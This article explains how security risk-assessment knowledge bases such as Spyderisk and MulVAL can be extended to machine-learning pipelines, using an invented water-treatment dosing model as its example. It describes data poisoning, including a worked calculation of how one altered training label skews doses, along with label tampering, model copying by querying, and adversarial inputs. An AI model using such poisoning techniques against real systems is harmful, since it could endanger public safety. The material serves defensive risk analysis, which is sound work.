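# Extending cyber-physical security knowledge bases to machine-learning components: assets, threats and controls

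## Security knowledge bases for cyber-physical systems and the gap that machine learning opens

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control physical equipment. Examples include water works, power grids, container ports, cars and hospital infusion pumps. Engineers once kept operational technology (the controllers, sensors and networks that run industrial equipment) separate from ordinary IT (servers, databases and internet connections), but in most of these systems they have now connected the two. This lets a technician check a pump from another city, but it also gives someone with a stolen office password a possible route to that pump. AlHarmali, Ali and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems* that the damage from such an attack can extend beyond money to public health and safety.

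A security knowledge base for cyber-physical systems is a machine-readable store of asset types, relationships, threats, consequences and controls that analysts can reuse across systems. An analyst describes a particular plant, and software compares the description with the store to identify what can go wrong there. The older approach relies on experts, spreadsheets and lists of threats. Phillips, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Knowledge-Based Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that this approach is no longer adequate for connected systems because the results are subjective and incomplete, and analysts often update them only once a year while the network and the known weaknesses keep changing.

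Industrial equipment makes the job harder still because it has to keep running, so a security update or reboot that would be routine in an office can be a problem. AlHarmali and colleagues reviewed 28 methods of assessing cyber risk in cyber-physical systems, published between 2014 and 2023, and found their effectiveness limited. The review excluded methods for systems still being designed, so its finding does not cover one of the main uses of a knowledge base.

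Most security knowledge bases for cyber-physical systems predate the use of machine-learning models as components of plants and vehicles. A typical one can therefore represent a stolen file, but has no entry for a training set that an attacker has secretly altered or a model that an attacker has copied by querying it enough times.

### The vocabulary of risk

The basic terms come from two international standards. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2018), the fifth edition of ISO 27000, supplied the general vocabulary. Spyderisk, the Southampton tool that Phillips and colleagues describe, follows it. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), better known as ISO 27005, gives guidance on managing risk and includes its own definitions. A dairy that pasteurises milk can illustrate these terms. A small industrial computer holds the pasteuriser at the temperature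 set in a recipe file.

Neither standard defines "asset", even though ISO 27005 offers an approach that starts from assets. Phillips and colleagues offer a practical rule that an asset is anything of value to the organisation, plus anything the analyst needs to include for the assessment to work. The recipe file is an asset because it has value to the organisation, and the network switch in the corridor is one because an attack on the recipe might pass through it.

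ISO 27005 defines a threat as a "potential cause of an information security incident" that can damage a system or harm an organisation. For example, a contractor might plug an infected laptop into the dairy's network, and the malware might change the recipe. A threat can also be accidental, such as a technician who might mistype the temperature, and it counts even if nothing has happened yet. The standard defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an asset or control that can let such an event happen, such as outdated software on the pasteuriser's computer.

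ISO defines a consequence as an "outcome of an event affecting objectives". Here, the consequences are that the recipe is no longer what the dairy's engineers wrote (a loss of integrity) and that the milk leaves the pasteuriser too cool. The definition includes both good and bad outcomes, but security knowledge bases deal almost entirely with bad ones.

A control is a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", such as a setting on the switch that refuses unknown laptops. Phillips and colleagues note that one measure often does little alone. The setting makes the attack less likely only if somebody also keeps the list of permitted laptops up to date. They call such a combination a "control strategy" and use "control" for the single measure.

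ISO 27005 defines risk very broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Analysts work with the level of risk, which combines the consequences and their likelihood. An altered recipe may be unlikely, but it could make customers ill, so it can rank above a label printer that jams every month.

The definitions of these words have moved. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the sixth edition of ISO 27000, appeared in July 2026 and is "no longer a terminology document". According to IsecT's commentary *ISO/IEC 27000* (2026), it keeps only 12 definitions, and the official wording of the rest remains on ISO's online platform.

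### What different knowledge bases produce

Spyderisk uses its knowledge base to simulate cause and effect. An expert writes the general knowledge base once. A risk analyst then uses the types it contains to draw a system model, which describes how one particular plant is meant to work. The software finds every place in the model where a threat could arise, and follows each consequence to the further threats it makes more likely. The analyst gets a list of threats ordered by risk level, the chains that connect them, and a choice of controls. Phillips and colleagues count 205 asset classes and 179 relationship types in the knowledge base for networked systems. An analyst places only 64 of the asset classes and 43 of the relationship types by hand, and the software infers the others.

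*Toward Cybersecurity Testing and Monitoring of IoT Ecosystems* (2025) contrasts this simulation with other methods, which it describes as largely checklists and human judgement. This slightly overstates how distinctive Spyderisk is. Phillips and colleagues themselves list two commercial products, IriusRisk and ThreatModeler, that also look up threats automatically from the types of asset in a model. They say such products do not adequately cover how a problem in one asset spreads to others.

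MulVAL, an older research tool, produces an attack graph, which links each attack step possible in a system to its preconditions. It derives these steps from if-then rules. For example, if an attacker can send traffic to a server, and the server runs a service with an exploitable flaw, then the attacker can run programs on that server. The conclusion of one rule can be a precondition of the next, so the graph can extend from, say, the internet connection to whatever the analyst wants to protect. In its basic form, the graph shows the possible attack routes but not how much harm an attack would cause.

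Other knowledge bases are catalogues that analysts read, deciding for themselves which entries apply to a given plant. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK for industrial control systems, which describes the techniques attackers use against industrial equipment, and ATLAS, a counterpart for attacks on AI. Both also exist as data files, but neither comes with an engine that derives a plant's risks from its layout.

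*A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) presents a machine-readable graph that software uses to recommend a defence against a given attack on an AI system. The first recommendation was correct for 39% of held-out attacks, almost 20 percentage points better than the best text-only method. Matching defences to attacks in general is useful, but it is a different task from working out which attacks a particular plant is vulnerable to.

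Software that uses these rule stores can report only the threats someone has written into them, a shared weakness that matters a great deal for machine learning. Phillips and colleagues describe Spyderisk's assessments as consistent and complete "within the limits of the model". An analyst reading a long, orderly list of threats gets no hint that one is missing, whereas someone working with a spreadsheet might stop to consider what had been left out.

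### From raw data to prediction

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called model parameters. A procedure called training, not a programmer, sets these numbers by working through examples. The machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps and stores that turns raw data into a trained model and delivers the model's predictions.

The running example is an invented water works. Sensors measure the flow, temperature and organic matter of the river water coming in, and the chlorine left in the drinking water going out. Their readings go into a data store. Every night a training server uses the stored readings to retrain a model that predicts how much chlorine the incoming water needs. During the day, the model runs behind an inference endpoint, the interface that receives inputs for a deployed model and returns its predictions. The endpoint sends each prediction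 as a dosing set-point, or target value, to a controller that drives the chlorine pump. An operator watches the set-points and the outlet readings on a screen, and can switch to manual dosing.

Each night, the training server first extracts recent readings from the store. A validation step then removes implausible readings, such as a water temperature of 90 degrees. Preparation turns the rest into tidy records and may add calculated values, such as the average flow over the past six hours. Each record also needs a label, which in this plant is the right dose. Software works this out afterwards from the chlorine left at the outlet. If too little is left, the right dose would have been higher.

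The server now divides the records into three sets. On the training set, the training algorithm repeatedly computes a dose for each record with the current parameters, compares it with the label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Engineers or software use the validation set to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings of the training procedure that stay fixed during a run, such as how large each adjustment may be. The third set, which plays no part in training, is for testing the finished model's accuracy on records it has not yet processed. If the new model does better than yesterday's, the server deploys it by copying it to the endpoint.

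Snowmelt, drought and autumn leaves change the river, and with it the relation between the readings and the right dose, so a model trained in March may do badly in October. This change in the relation is called concept drift, and it is the reason to repeat all this.

Retraining also distinguishes a model in production from one in a laboratory. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) compare the two settings in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. In a research pipeline, a data scientist works on one computer with a fixed set of data and starts each step by hand. A production pipeline takes in live data, usually runs on a cluster of computers, and moves from one step to the next automatically. They list 15 components of a typical production pipeline, including stores for prepared data and past models, and a monitor that detects falling accuracy.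 They used Uber's and Google's platforms as reference points, so a water utility would probably need fewer components. For example, one component tests a new model on a small share of live data before full release, and a utility may not want to run such tests on drinking water.

Automation is the part that applies even to a small plant, and it matters for security because people may not see the data before it is used. At the hypothetical water works, no one looks at the records between the sensor and the pump, so any record that passes validation overnight helps set the dose the next morning.

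### Any file and a training file

MulVAL, as Bitton and colleagues describe it, represents each computer by its installed software, running services, file permissions and network connections. It does not represent what the software is for. A rule can therefore be used to infer that an attacker is able to change a file on the data store, but the result is the same whether or not the file holds the model's training data. Yet someone who changes training data can influence the model's later decisions, and so extend the attack well beyond the computer that holds the file.

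A toy calculation shows how. Suppose the water works used the simplest possible model, in which the chlorine dose equals the organic-matter reading multiplied by one parameter, w. Three past records have readings of 1, 2 and 3 milligrams per litre, and the right doses were also 1, 2 and 3. The usual way to fit w, by least squares, is to add up each reading times its dose and divide by the sum of the squared readings:

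w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 14/14 = 1

Now an intruder changes the last dose from 3 to 1.5. The top line becomes 1 + 4 + 4.5 = 9.5, and w falls to about 0.68. Every later dose is now roughly a third too low, even on days when the reading is 1, although the intruder never touched the record for such a day. A real model has many more parameters and records, so one altered value would move it far less, and the effect need not be spread so evenly, but an intruder could still change the model's output by altering its training data. The intruder needed access only to the data store, not to the endpoint, the controller or the pump. Locking the intruder out the next morning does not correct the dose, because the bad value of w stays in use until someone restores an older model or retrains on clean records.

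Bitton and colleagues also point out that conventional tools deal with flaws in software and networks, most of which a supplier can patch, whereas machine-learning models can fail because of limits in the learning algorithms themselves. An attacker can exploit these limits with a carefully altered input even when every program works as intended. Software libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox measure how easily such inputs fool a given model, but they don't cover the plant around it. An engineer may therefore learn that a model is easy to fool without learning whether anyone could get the misleading input to it, or what would happen next.

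Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who include a researcher from the US standards agency NIST, call existing risk-analysis frameworks "no longer very suitable" for machine-learning systems, and the UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* warns that traditional practices may fall short. The contrast between files in general and training files is more helpful than either statement, because it shows that the knowledge bases would need to record what each piece of data is used for.

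In 2021, Bitton and colleagues tried to fill this gap by extending MulVAL with attacks on machine-learning systems. In 2025, Senior and Taylor began to extend Spyderisk's knowledge base, and they describe the work as ongoing in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*.

The gap Senior and Taylor faced was probably narrower than MulVAL's. Spyderisk's knowledge base already covered data, software processes, hardware, networks, people and places, so an analyst could enter the training records as data and the training program as a process, and the ordinary threats to each would apply. Senior and Taylor had to add types that distinguish training data from other data, relationships such as the one between a training algorithm and the data it trains on, and new consequences, including loss of accuracy. An analyst needs that last consequence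 to describe the water works attack. After the intruder's change, the set-point still reaches the controller on time, from the right sender and exactly as the endpoint sent it, but its value is a third too low.

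## How a knowledge base derives threats and risk levels from a system model

Spyderisk separates general security knowledge from the software that applies it. The software contains the method of calculation, but it needs a knowledge base, such as the network knowledge base that Phillips and colleagues use, before it can assess anything. An expert can therefore add new equipment or attacks to the knowledge base without changing the software. Senior, Carmichael and colleagues did this for connected medical devices in *Knowledge Modelling for Automated Risk Assessment of Cybersecurity and Indirect Patient Harms*, adding consequences such as misdiagnosis and delayed treatment. An expert can extend the knowledge base to machine learning in the same way.

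The network knowledge base contains 205 asset classes, 179 relationship types, 423 construction patterns (rules that fill gaps in an analyst's model) and 595 threats. The experts who maintain it generally add an asset class only when they need it to identify a threat, to show where a control is located, or to describe a different kind of trustworthiness. For example, databases have their own class because SQL injection, which inserts an attacker's commands into a database query, works only on databases.

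### What the analyst enters

A system model consists of assets and the directed relationships between them, such as "hosts", "reads" or "interacts with". It describes the plant working as intended, so the analyst does not draw attackers or faults. For the water works when the operator sets the chlorine dose by hand, the analyst might draw an office network and a plant network with a router between them, a clerk who reads email on an office laptop, the operator, and the workstation that sends set-points to the pump controller. One icon can represent a whole group, so one clerk and one laptop are enough for an office of any size.

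The analyst also marks the controls already in place and sets an impact level for each consequence that would harm the utility directly. For example, losing control of the pump might have a High impact. The router needs no impact level, because the software traces the consequences of a compromised router.

Finally, the analyst reviews the trust assumptions. These are levels for each asset's trustworthiness attributes, and the expert who wrote the knowledge base has already given them default values. A person has six attributes, including astuteness (the ability to spot a deceptive email, for instance) and benevolence (freedom from malicious motives). Data has six as well, which the set-point can illustrate:

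- **Confidentiality:** only the right people and programs can read the set-point.
- **Integrity:** its value is free from corruption.
- **Availability:** the controller can get it when needed.
- **Authenticity:** nobody has forged it, or altered it to make the controller misbehave.
- **Health:** it carries no self-spreading malware.
- **Timeliness:** it is today's set-point and not last week's.

Each attribute has a matching consequence, usually named "loss of" the attribute. Loss of authenticity always implies loss of integrity, but the reverse is not true, since a failing disk can corrupt a number without anyone forging it.

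### Filling the gaps in the model

An attack may depend on any network path, but no analyst would want to draw them all by hand, so construction patterns add what is missing. Each pattern is a rule that adds certain assets or relationships wherever a given arrangement occurs. For example, if a computer hosts a program and a person interacts with that program, one pattern adds that the person also interacts with the computer. Another expands the single icon for an industrial controller into the data and processes inside it, so that the ordinary threats to data and processes apply there too.

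The patterns run in a fixed order because later ones may depend on what earlier ones added. Some repeat until nothing more matches, so a short rule can build a long path. In a simplified example, if A can reach B, B connects to C, and the model has no path from A to C, the pattern might add one. Each run extends the paths by one step, and the last condition stops the pattern from adding the same path forever.

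The expanded model shows which programs use which services, what route they use, and where each piece of data is stored, held in memory or in transit. At the water works, it would have separate entries for the set-point in the workstation's memory and in transit across the plant network, because an attacker would need different means to change each. It also records where portable devices go. An intruder who compromises a laptop at the clerk's home does not automatically gain access to the office, but data the clerk opened at the office may be exposed.

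### Finding the threats

Spyderisk next searches the expanded model for threats. Every threat in the knowledge base has a matching pattern made up of nodes, which represent assets, and links, which represent the relationships between them. The threat applies only where the model fits this pattern. A root node must match exactly one asset, a mandatory node must match at least one, an optional node can match any number or none, and a prohibited node must match none. Links can also be mandatory or prohibited, and a pattern can require two nodes to match different assets.

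In one of the 595 threats, a stranger on another network exploits a flaw in a computer's software without logging in. The threat's pattern includes the computer, its network interface and a path from the other network. The person who looks after the computer is an optional node, so the threat applies whether or not the system model includes that person. A pattern for tampering by passers-by could have a locked building as a prohibited node, so that the threat would apply only to equipment outside one.

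The expert adds the threat's causes, its consequences and the control strategies that limit it to the matching pattern. The causes determine whether the threat is primary or secondary. A primary threat is an accidental or deliberate event, such as the exploit just described, and it becomes more likely as the trustworthiness of the assets involved falls. A secondary threat is the unavoidable result of an earlier consequence. For example, a pump controller that receives a forged set-point will follow it. Many secondary threats have no control strategy, because nothing can intervene between the cause and the effect. The analyst has to stop an earlier step in the sequence or change the plant's design.

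A control strategy takes effect only if all its controls are in place. Each strategy has a level of effectiveness, which caps the threat's likelihood. Phillips and colleagues rate most strategies as completely effective, an assumption that is harder to defend for machine-learning controls.

A strategy can also make a new threat possible. Spyderisk includes password guessing as a threat only where the plant uses passwords, so adding a password may remove one risk from the analyst's list and add another.

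### No vulnerabilities and no attackers

Spyderisk has no class for vulnerabilities, which is surprising in a security tool. Most comparable schemes define a threat as the exploitation of a vulnerability, so their software cannot infer the threat until someone has entered the vulnerability. Phillips and colleagues wanted to infer threats from the plant's layout and ask the analyst about weaknesses afterwards. (The overview diagram that Senior and colleagues adapted from ISO's vocabulary does mention vulnerabilities, but Spyderisk's core set of classes does not include them.)

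The system model represents weaknesses as missing controls or lower trustworthiness. For example, untrained staff lack a "security training" control, while a flaw in the workstation's software is represented as lower trustworthiness. Separate trustworthiness attributes cover features such as whether a stranger can exploit the flaw from any network or without logging in. These attributes come from version 2 of CVSS, a public system for scoring software flaws.

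A newly discovered flaw therefore rarely needs a new entry. The generic threats already cover Log4shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, and the analyst only has to lower the right levels. Software can also do this. *Toward Cybersecurity Testing and Monitoring of IoT Ecosystems* describes a project in which findings from vulnerability scanners and other detection tools update the risk assessment while the system is running. The drawback is that a low level records how bad a weakness is but not what it is, so the calculation treats two different flaws the same if they lower the same attributes by the same amount.

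The knowledge base has no class for attackers. A threat counts as a potential cause of harm whether or not anyone has the motive, skill or opportunity to carry it out. The analyst represents a disloyal employee by lowering that role's benevolence, and outsiders by lowering the trustworthiness of whatever they can reach. Users of the internet have Very low trustworthiness by default. The analyst sets the software's trustworthiness lower for more skilled attackers, because they can use flaws that are harder to exploit. The expert gives each threat a fixed frequency, which reflects outside factors such as the complexity of the attack and the resources it requires.

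This approach works well for identifying what could go wrong in a plant, but it is more awkward for assessing what a particular attacker could do. To compare an amateur hacker with a foreign intelligence service, the analyst has to change levels across the model and run the calculation twice.

### Calculating likelihood and risk

An early version of the method, built for air traffic control, used a Bayesian network, which represents cause and effect with probabilities. The Southampton group dropped it because it needed too many of them. A threat with four yes-or-no causes can require 16 probabilities, one for each combination. The current version uses six levels, and the same scale read in reverse measures trustworthiness:

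| Likelihood | Meaning | Matching trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Expected within minutes | Very low |
| High | Within hours or days | Low |
| Medium | About once a year | Medium |
| Low | Possible during the system's lifetime | High |
| Very low | Rare during the system's lifetime | Very high |
| Negligible | Safe to ignore | Safe |

The calculation has nine steps:

1. Set the likelihood of every threat and consequence to Negligible.
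2. Set every trustworthiness attribute to its default, usually Very high, or to the lower level the analyst has chosen.
3. Work out each primary threat's likelihood from the attributes that influence it and from its frequency. If a complete control strategy is in place, do not let the likelihood exceed its ceiling.
4. Do the same for each secondary threat, using the consequences that cause it.
5. Give each consequence the likelihood of the most likely threat that causes it.
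6. Lower any trustworthiness attribute that a consequence has undermined.
7. Return to step 3, unless the last pass changed nothing.
8. Look up the risk level of each consequence in a table of likelihood and impact.
9. Give each threat the highest risk level among all the consequences it leads to, directly or through other threats.

Step 6 can make further threats more likely, so the software makes repeated passes until one changes nothing. Senior and Taylor explain that a likelihood rises only if a new cause is more likely than the current one. Likelihoods never fall and trustworthiness never rises, so with six levels each value can change at most five times, and the passes must eventually end. For example, a model with 871 threats and 277 consequences has 1,148 likelihoods, which can rise at most 5,740 times in total.

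Two rules combine the likelihood levels. If a threat needs several causes together, it takes the likelihood of the least likely one. If a consequence has several alternative causes, it takes the likelihood of the most likely one. The first rule is cautious, because events can't occur together more often than the rarest of them occurs. The second can be too optimistic, because it ignores every cause except the most likely. Phillips and colleagues require each level to differ from the next by about a factor of ten, so ignoring one Low cause beside a Medium one makes little difference. But ten separate Low causes add up to roughly Medium, and Spyderisk would still report Low.

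The risk table ranks rare events with a high impact above frequent events with a low impact. Phillips and colleagues chose this ranking partly because of anecdotal evidence that people overestimate their ability to cope with rare events. In their results, when impact is High, risk is High at Medium likelihood, Medium at Low likelihood, Low at Very low likelihood, and Very low at Negligible likelihood. High risk calls for new controls immediately, even if that means shutting down part of the system. Medium risk is tolerable for a short time.

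### A forged set-point at the water works

Suppose the router at the water works lets office computers send messages to the plant network. The clerk's astuteness is Medium and the operator's is High. The workstation runs old software, so its trustworthiness is Low. An intruder on the office network could forge a set-point by exploiting the workstation or by guessing the operator's password for the pump controller. For simplicity, this example assumes that no threat's frequency reduces its likelihood. Spyderisk would produce a longer chain, but the levels below follow its rules.

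| | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Final level with patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk opens a malicious attachment (primary threat) | Negligible | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Intruder on the office network (consequence) | Negligible | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Trustworthiness of the network's users | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Intruder exploits the workstation (primary threat) | Negligible | Very low | Medium | Medium | Low |
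| Intruder guesses the password (primary threat) | Negligible | Very low | Low | Low | Low |
| Set-point loses authenticity (consequence) | Negligible | Very low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Controller follows the forged set-point (secondary threat) | Negligible | Negligible | Very low | Medium | Low |
| Utility loses control of the pump (consequence) | Negligible | Negligible | Very low | Medium | Low |

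To exploit the workstation, an intruder needs both access to the network and a flaw in the software. At the start of the first pass, the network's users have Very high trustworthiness, so the likelihood of the exploit is Very low despite the old software. By the end of that pass, the clerk's likely mistake has reduced the users' trustworthiness to Medium. In the second pass, the likelihood of the exploit rises to Medium, the lower of the levels for an intruder on the network (Medium) and a flaw in the workstation (High). Password guessing rises only to Low, because the operator is astute. The forged set-point takes the higher of these two likelihoods, Medium, and the likelihood of losing the pump reaches Medium in the third pass. A fourth pass changes nothing. Medium likelihood and High impact make the loss of the pump a High risk.

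The utility now completes a control strategy by patching the workstation regularly and training the technician who does it. Because a patch always arrives some time after the discovery of a flaw, Phillips and colleagues rate patching as highly but not completely effective. On the paired scale, this limits the exploit to Low, and the risk to the pump falls to Medium. Even a flawless workstation would not reduce that risk further, because password guessing alone keeps the forged set-point at Low. The utility would have to deal with the password or the router next.

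### The German steel mill

Phillips and colleagues tested the method on an attack that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reported in December 2014. Attackers used deceptive emails to get into a steelworks' office network and moved from there to the plant network, where control components began to fail. Staff could not shut down a furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage.

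The system model had 13 assets and 19 relationships. It included a corporate network with a laptop, an email program and staff, and a plant network with a workstation that controlled the furnace. A router joined the two networks, and another connected to the internet. The modellers added a systems administrator and a secure building, since the software would otherwise have treated the furnace as being in a public place. They left the staff's astuteness at Medium and raised the administrator's to High. They rated the impact of both loss of control and loss of reliability at the furnace as High. They also assumed some basic controls, such as passwords and a chip-and-PIN lock on the building.

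The construction patterns added 104 assets and 667 relationships, and the search found 871 threats in less than a minute. On the shortest of the most likely paths, a staff member opens a malicious attachment. The intruder then exploits the workstation from the corporate network, takes over the furnace control program and sends false data to the furnace. Loss of control had a likelihood of Medium and a risk level of High.

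Next, the modellers blocked traffic from the corporate network to the plant network at the router. The likelihood fell to Low and the risk to Medium. The intruder's best option was now to exploit the router, remove the block and try passwords on the furnace. A second firewall rule to protect the router and a security certification for it reduced loss of control to Negligible and loss of reliability to Very low. The remaining threat came from the lock, which could keep the administrator out of the building, for instance after the loss of an access card.

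Phillips and colleagues conclude that their analysis matches the actual incident, but little is publicly known about it. They built the model from a case study, *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2014), which rates the credibility of the available information at 4 out of 5 and its technical detail at only 2. The BSI was the sole source. Lee and colleagues say that the attackers' move into the plant network and the final, damaging stage are both unknown. They suggest, based on similar cases, that the attackers probably crossed through trusted connections between the networks. Phillips and colleagues included such a connection in their model, and Spyderisk found a path through it, so its result for the middle of the attack matches an informed guess that had already shaped its input.

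CyOTE, a US programme on the security of operational technology, later published a reconstruction, the *Precursor Analysis Report*. The report names Thyssenkrupp as the victim but also relies on public information.

The case shows that the chaining works and that the tool can find a plausible route from an email to a furnace without anyone specifying the attack in advance. It cannot show how many of the 871 threats were realistic or how many others the knowledge base missed. A stronger test would use several well-documented incidents and analysts who did not know how the attacks happened.

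The likelihood levels also look too high if read literally. Medium means about once a year, so a mill like the one in the model would lose control of its furnace almost annually. Yet PBS NOVA's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage* cites a report that the German attack was only the second confirmed case anywhere of a wholly digital attack destroying equipment. Many attacks probably go unreported, and Spyderisk's defaults generally assume the worst about outsiders. Even so, the levels are probably more useful for comparing routes and controls than for predicting how often attacks will succeed.

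## New assets and relationships for data, models, training and serving

Engineers divide up a machine-learning pipeline in many different ways, so an expert who gave every named part its own entry would soon have dozens of new types to maintain. Spyderisk's rule keeps the number down: a new asset class has to identify a threat, provide a place for a control, or vary a trustworthiness attribute. Surridge, Senior and Guthrie (2025), in *Cybersecurity*, explain how an expert applies this in practice. The expert tries to write the threat with the existing types, and adds something only when that fails. It can fail for several reasons:

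- The threat affects only some of the assets in a class, so the class needs a subtype.
- The threat depends on a relationship that the knowledge base lacks.
- The causes or effects do not belong to any single asset. For example, someone who impersonates a client harms neither the client program nor the service, only the connection between them, so the connection itself becomes an asset.

The expert then gives the new type its attributes and looks for older threats that affect it too.

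In data poisoning, someone alters or adds training data so that the model misbehaves. This attack affects only the data that a training program learns from, so the knowledge base needs a subtype for that data.

### The nine types in Senior and Taylor's schematic

Senior and Taylor add two kinds of software process, the model and the training algorithm, and seven kinds of data: training data, testing data, validation data, hyperparameters, model parameters, inputs and predictions. Their schematic has a training half, in which the algorithm turns training data into parameters, and a usage half, in which the model combines the parameters with an input to produce a prediction. An analyst can draw either half alone or join them in a cycle. The water works needs the cycle because it retrains its dosing model every night, so a problem in one half can reach the other by morning.

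Other schemes don't separate the model from its parameters this way. Bitton and colleagues list the model as a file. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) puts models and parameters in a "data" layer with passwords and source code. The separation suits the water works better because the program that computes the dose may stay the same for months while the parameters change nightly, and an intruder could replace the parameters without touching the program.

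The new types inherit consequences, attributes and rules from their parent types. Phillips and colleagues give an application process eight possible consequences, including overload, malware infection, outdated inputs and loss of reliability (errors that are too frequent or too severe). All of these could happen to the dosing model. The seven data types inherit the six attributes of data, from confidentiality to timeliness, and the rules that track copies in storage, in memory and in transit. The expert therefore doesn't need a new entry for a thief who copies the parameter file from a disk.

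Inheritance also covers part of data poisoning. Surridge and colleagues describe a general threat in which incorrect input causes errors in a process and then incorrect output. Spyderisk could probably use this threat to trace the effects of a corrupted training file to the chlorine set-point, but the threat treats everything the training program reads in the same way. A corrupted training record changes the model's parameters, whereas a corrupted testing record leaves them unchanged but may let a bad model pass its test. The analyst would see these as one problem, although they need different remedies.

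Inheritance also misses attacks that leave every file and program intact, such as copying a model by collecting its answers.

To model poisoning, Senior and Taylor add a "usesToTrain" relationship between the training algorithm and the training data. Their example matching pattern requires both asset types and this link. The link alone would be enough, since any data the algorithm trains on is training data. Relying on the link would also be more flexible, because the same river reading can be an input to the current model and later be used to train a new one.

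Some of the nine types are not yet justified under the rule. The threats that Senior and Taylor describe start with either faulty training data or a malicious user who alters the model's inputs, and none of them involves testing data, validation data or hyperparameters. There is a good case for including testing data, because corrupting it can hide a bad model. The case for hyperparameters is weaker. Changing the size of each training adjustment can ruin a model, but a corrupted settings file can ruin many other programs too.

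### Accuracy and fairness

Senior and Taylor also add three trustworthiness attributes, each with a paired consequence:

| Attribute | Belongs to | Consequence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Data | Loss of accuracy | The output is correct when compared with reality |
| Fairness | Data | Loss of fairness | The data represents people equitably, and someone manages harmful bias |
| Fair processing | Process | Loss of fair processing | The outputs are equitable, without harmful bias or undue detriment |

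Accuracy covers accidental faults as well as attacks. If algae cover a sensor at the water works, its readings become less accurate without any tampering. Since the attribute belongs to data in general, it also applies to older assets, such as a set-point that the operator types by hand. Processes have no accuracy attribute, presumably because reliability already covers a process that makes too many errors.

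Fairness matters less at a plant that treats water from one river for everyone. It would matter if the utility used a model to decide which districts get new pipes first. Ruston McAleer and Borotis describe the wider project behind this work, THEMIS 5.0, which has pilots in healthcare, port operations and journalism. Port operators in the project warned about models that favour certain vessels or companies.

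The same operators particularly emphasize robustness, a model's stability when conditions change. Senior and Taylor's first version has no attribute for this. They chose to begin with accuracy and fairness, although their main sources, the frameworks from ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and NIST, list 11 and seven qualities respectively. For the water works, robustness would probably have been a better choice than fairness. An analyst who knows that the dosing model fails during floods can record a lower reliability for it, but the model then looks equally unreliable in dry weather.

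### Which pipeline components need a type

Bitton and colleagues compiled their list of 15 production components to describe a pipeline rather than to suit Spyderisk, so it is a useful test of Spyderisk's rule. The last column below applies the rule to each component.

| Component | Function | New type? |
|---|---|---|
| Data lake | Stores and processes large volumes of data | No, a database is enough |
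| Data extraction | Selects and combines data from the lake | No, an ordinary process |
| Data validation | Checks fresh data for anomalies | No, a control, sometimes with a process |
| Data preparation | Cleans, transforms and splits the data | No, an ordinary process |
| Feature store | Keeps calculated values for reuse | No, a database with extra relationships |
| Data labelling | Attaches the right answer to each record | Yes, for the labels |
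| Feature selection | Chooses which values the model will use | No, an ordinary process |
| Model training | Produces a trained model | Yes, the training algorithm |
| Model | Holds what training produced | Yes, the model and its parameters |
| Model repository | Stores models, versions and settings | No, a database |
| Offline evaluation | Measures a new model on test data | No, a process that reads testing data |
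| Offline validation | Checks that the new model beats a baseline | No, a control, sometimes with a process |
| Online validation | Compares models on a small share of live data | No, a second model |
| Model serving | Delivers predictions | Yes, the inference endpoint |
| Performance monitoring | Detects falling performance | No, but it needs a new relationship |

Most of the components are ordinary databases and processes. Bitton and colleagues made a similar simplification when they extended MulVAL. They represent operations such as normalising data or extracting features with one kind of fact, a "data transformation job", which records the job's inputs, its outputs and the computers involved. For pipelines that run on a cluster, a rule copies each job from the cluster's gateway to its worker computers. Spyderisk's older entries can add the computers and network inside a data centre, which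 provide some of what a cluster needs.

A feature store does not seem to need its own asset type. In Bitton and colleagues' demonstration, an attacker can use SQL injection to tamper with the training data inside one, but SQL injection is a threat to any database, and Spyderisk already includes it. A feature store is unusual because it can supply the same values to training and to the live model, so one change may affect both. Two relationships from the same data, one to training and one to the live model, can represent this.

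At the water works, the labels depend on the outlet sensor. Someone who made that sensor read too high would lower every label, and the next model would learn to add too little chlorine, even though the river readings in the same records would still be correct. The expert needs a separate type for labels to describe this threat and to give the analyst somewhere to put a control, such as a second outlet sensor.

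Data validation is a borderline case between an asset and a control. Surridge and colleagues recommend leaving out an asset whose only purpose is to implement a security measure, unless it is a single point of failure. A large company with several independent checks on its training data could model them as controls. At the water works, one program screens every record, and an intruder who disables it removes the only check before training. The system model should therefore include as processes both that program and the one that decides each night whether the new model is good enough to deploy.

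The performance monitor can be modelled as an ordinary process, except that it may trigger retraining or new data collection. Bitton and colleagues represent these two triggers as separate facts. Spyderisk would need a "triggers" relationship, because an attacker who can make the monitor report a problem could choose when the plant retrains its model.

The inference endpoint should have its own type mainly because it is the natural place for controls, such as a limit on the number of queries. It also determines how much an outsider can learn, since it might return only a decision or also the model's confidence score. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) treats gaining access to a model as an attacker's goal in its own right, with levels of access that go up to full knowledge of the model's internals.

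*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) reflects this difference by making "output details" a separate asset type, because some attacks depend on them. Its other seven asset types are inputs, outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters, the criteria for validation or monitoring, and the results. An attacker can use the results to find where a model is weak. None of the eight is a program, because the method adds AI assets to a security analysis that already covers the software. Spyderisk needs the programs as well, because errors in training data reach the parameters through the training algorithm.

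### Part of a dataset

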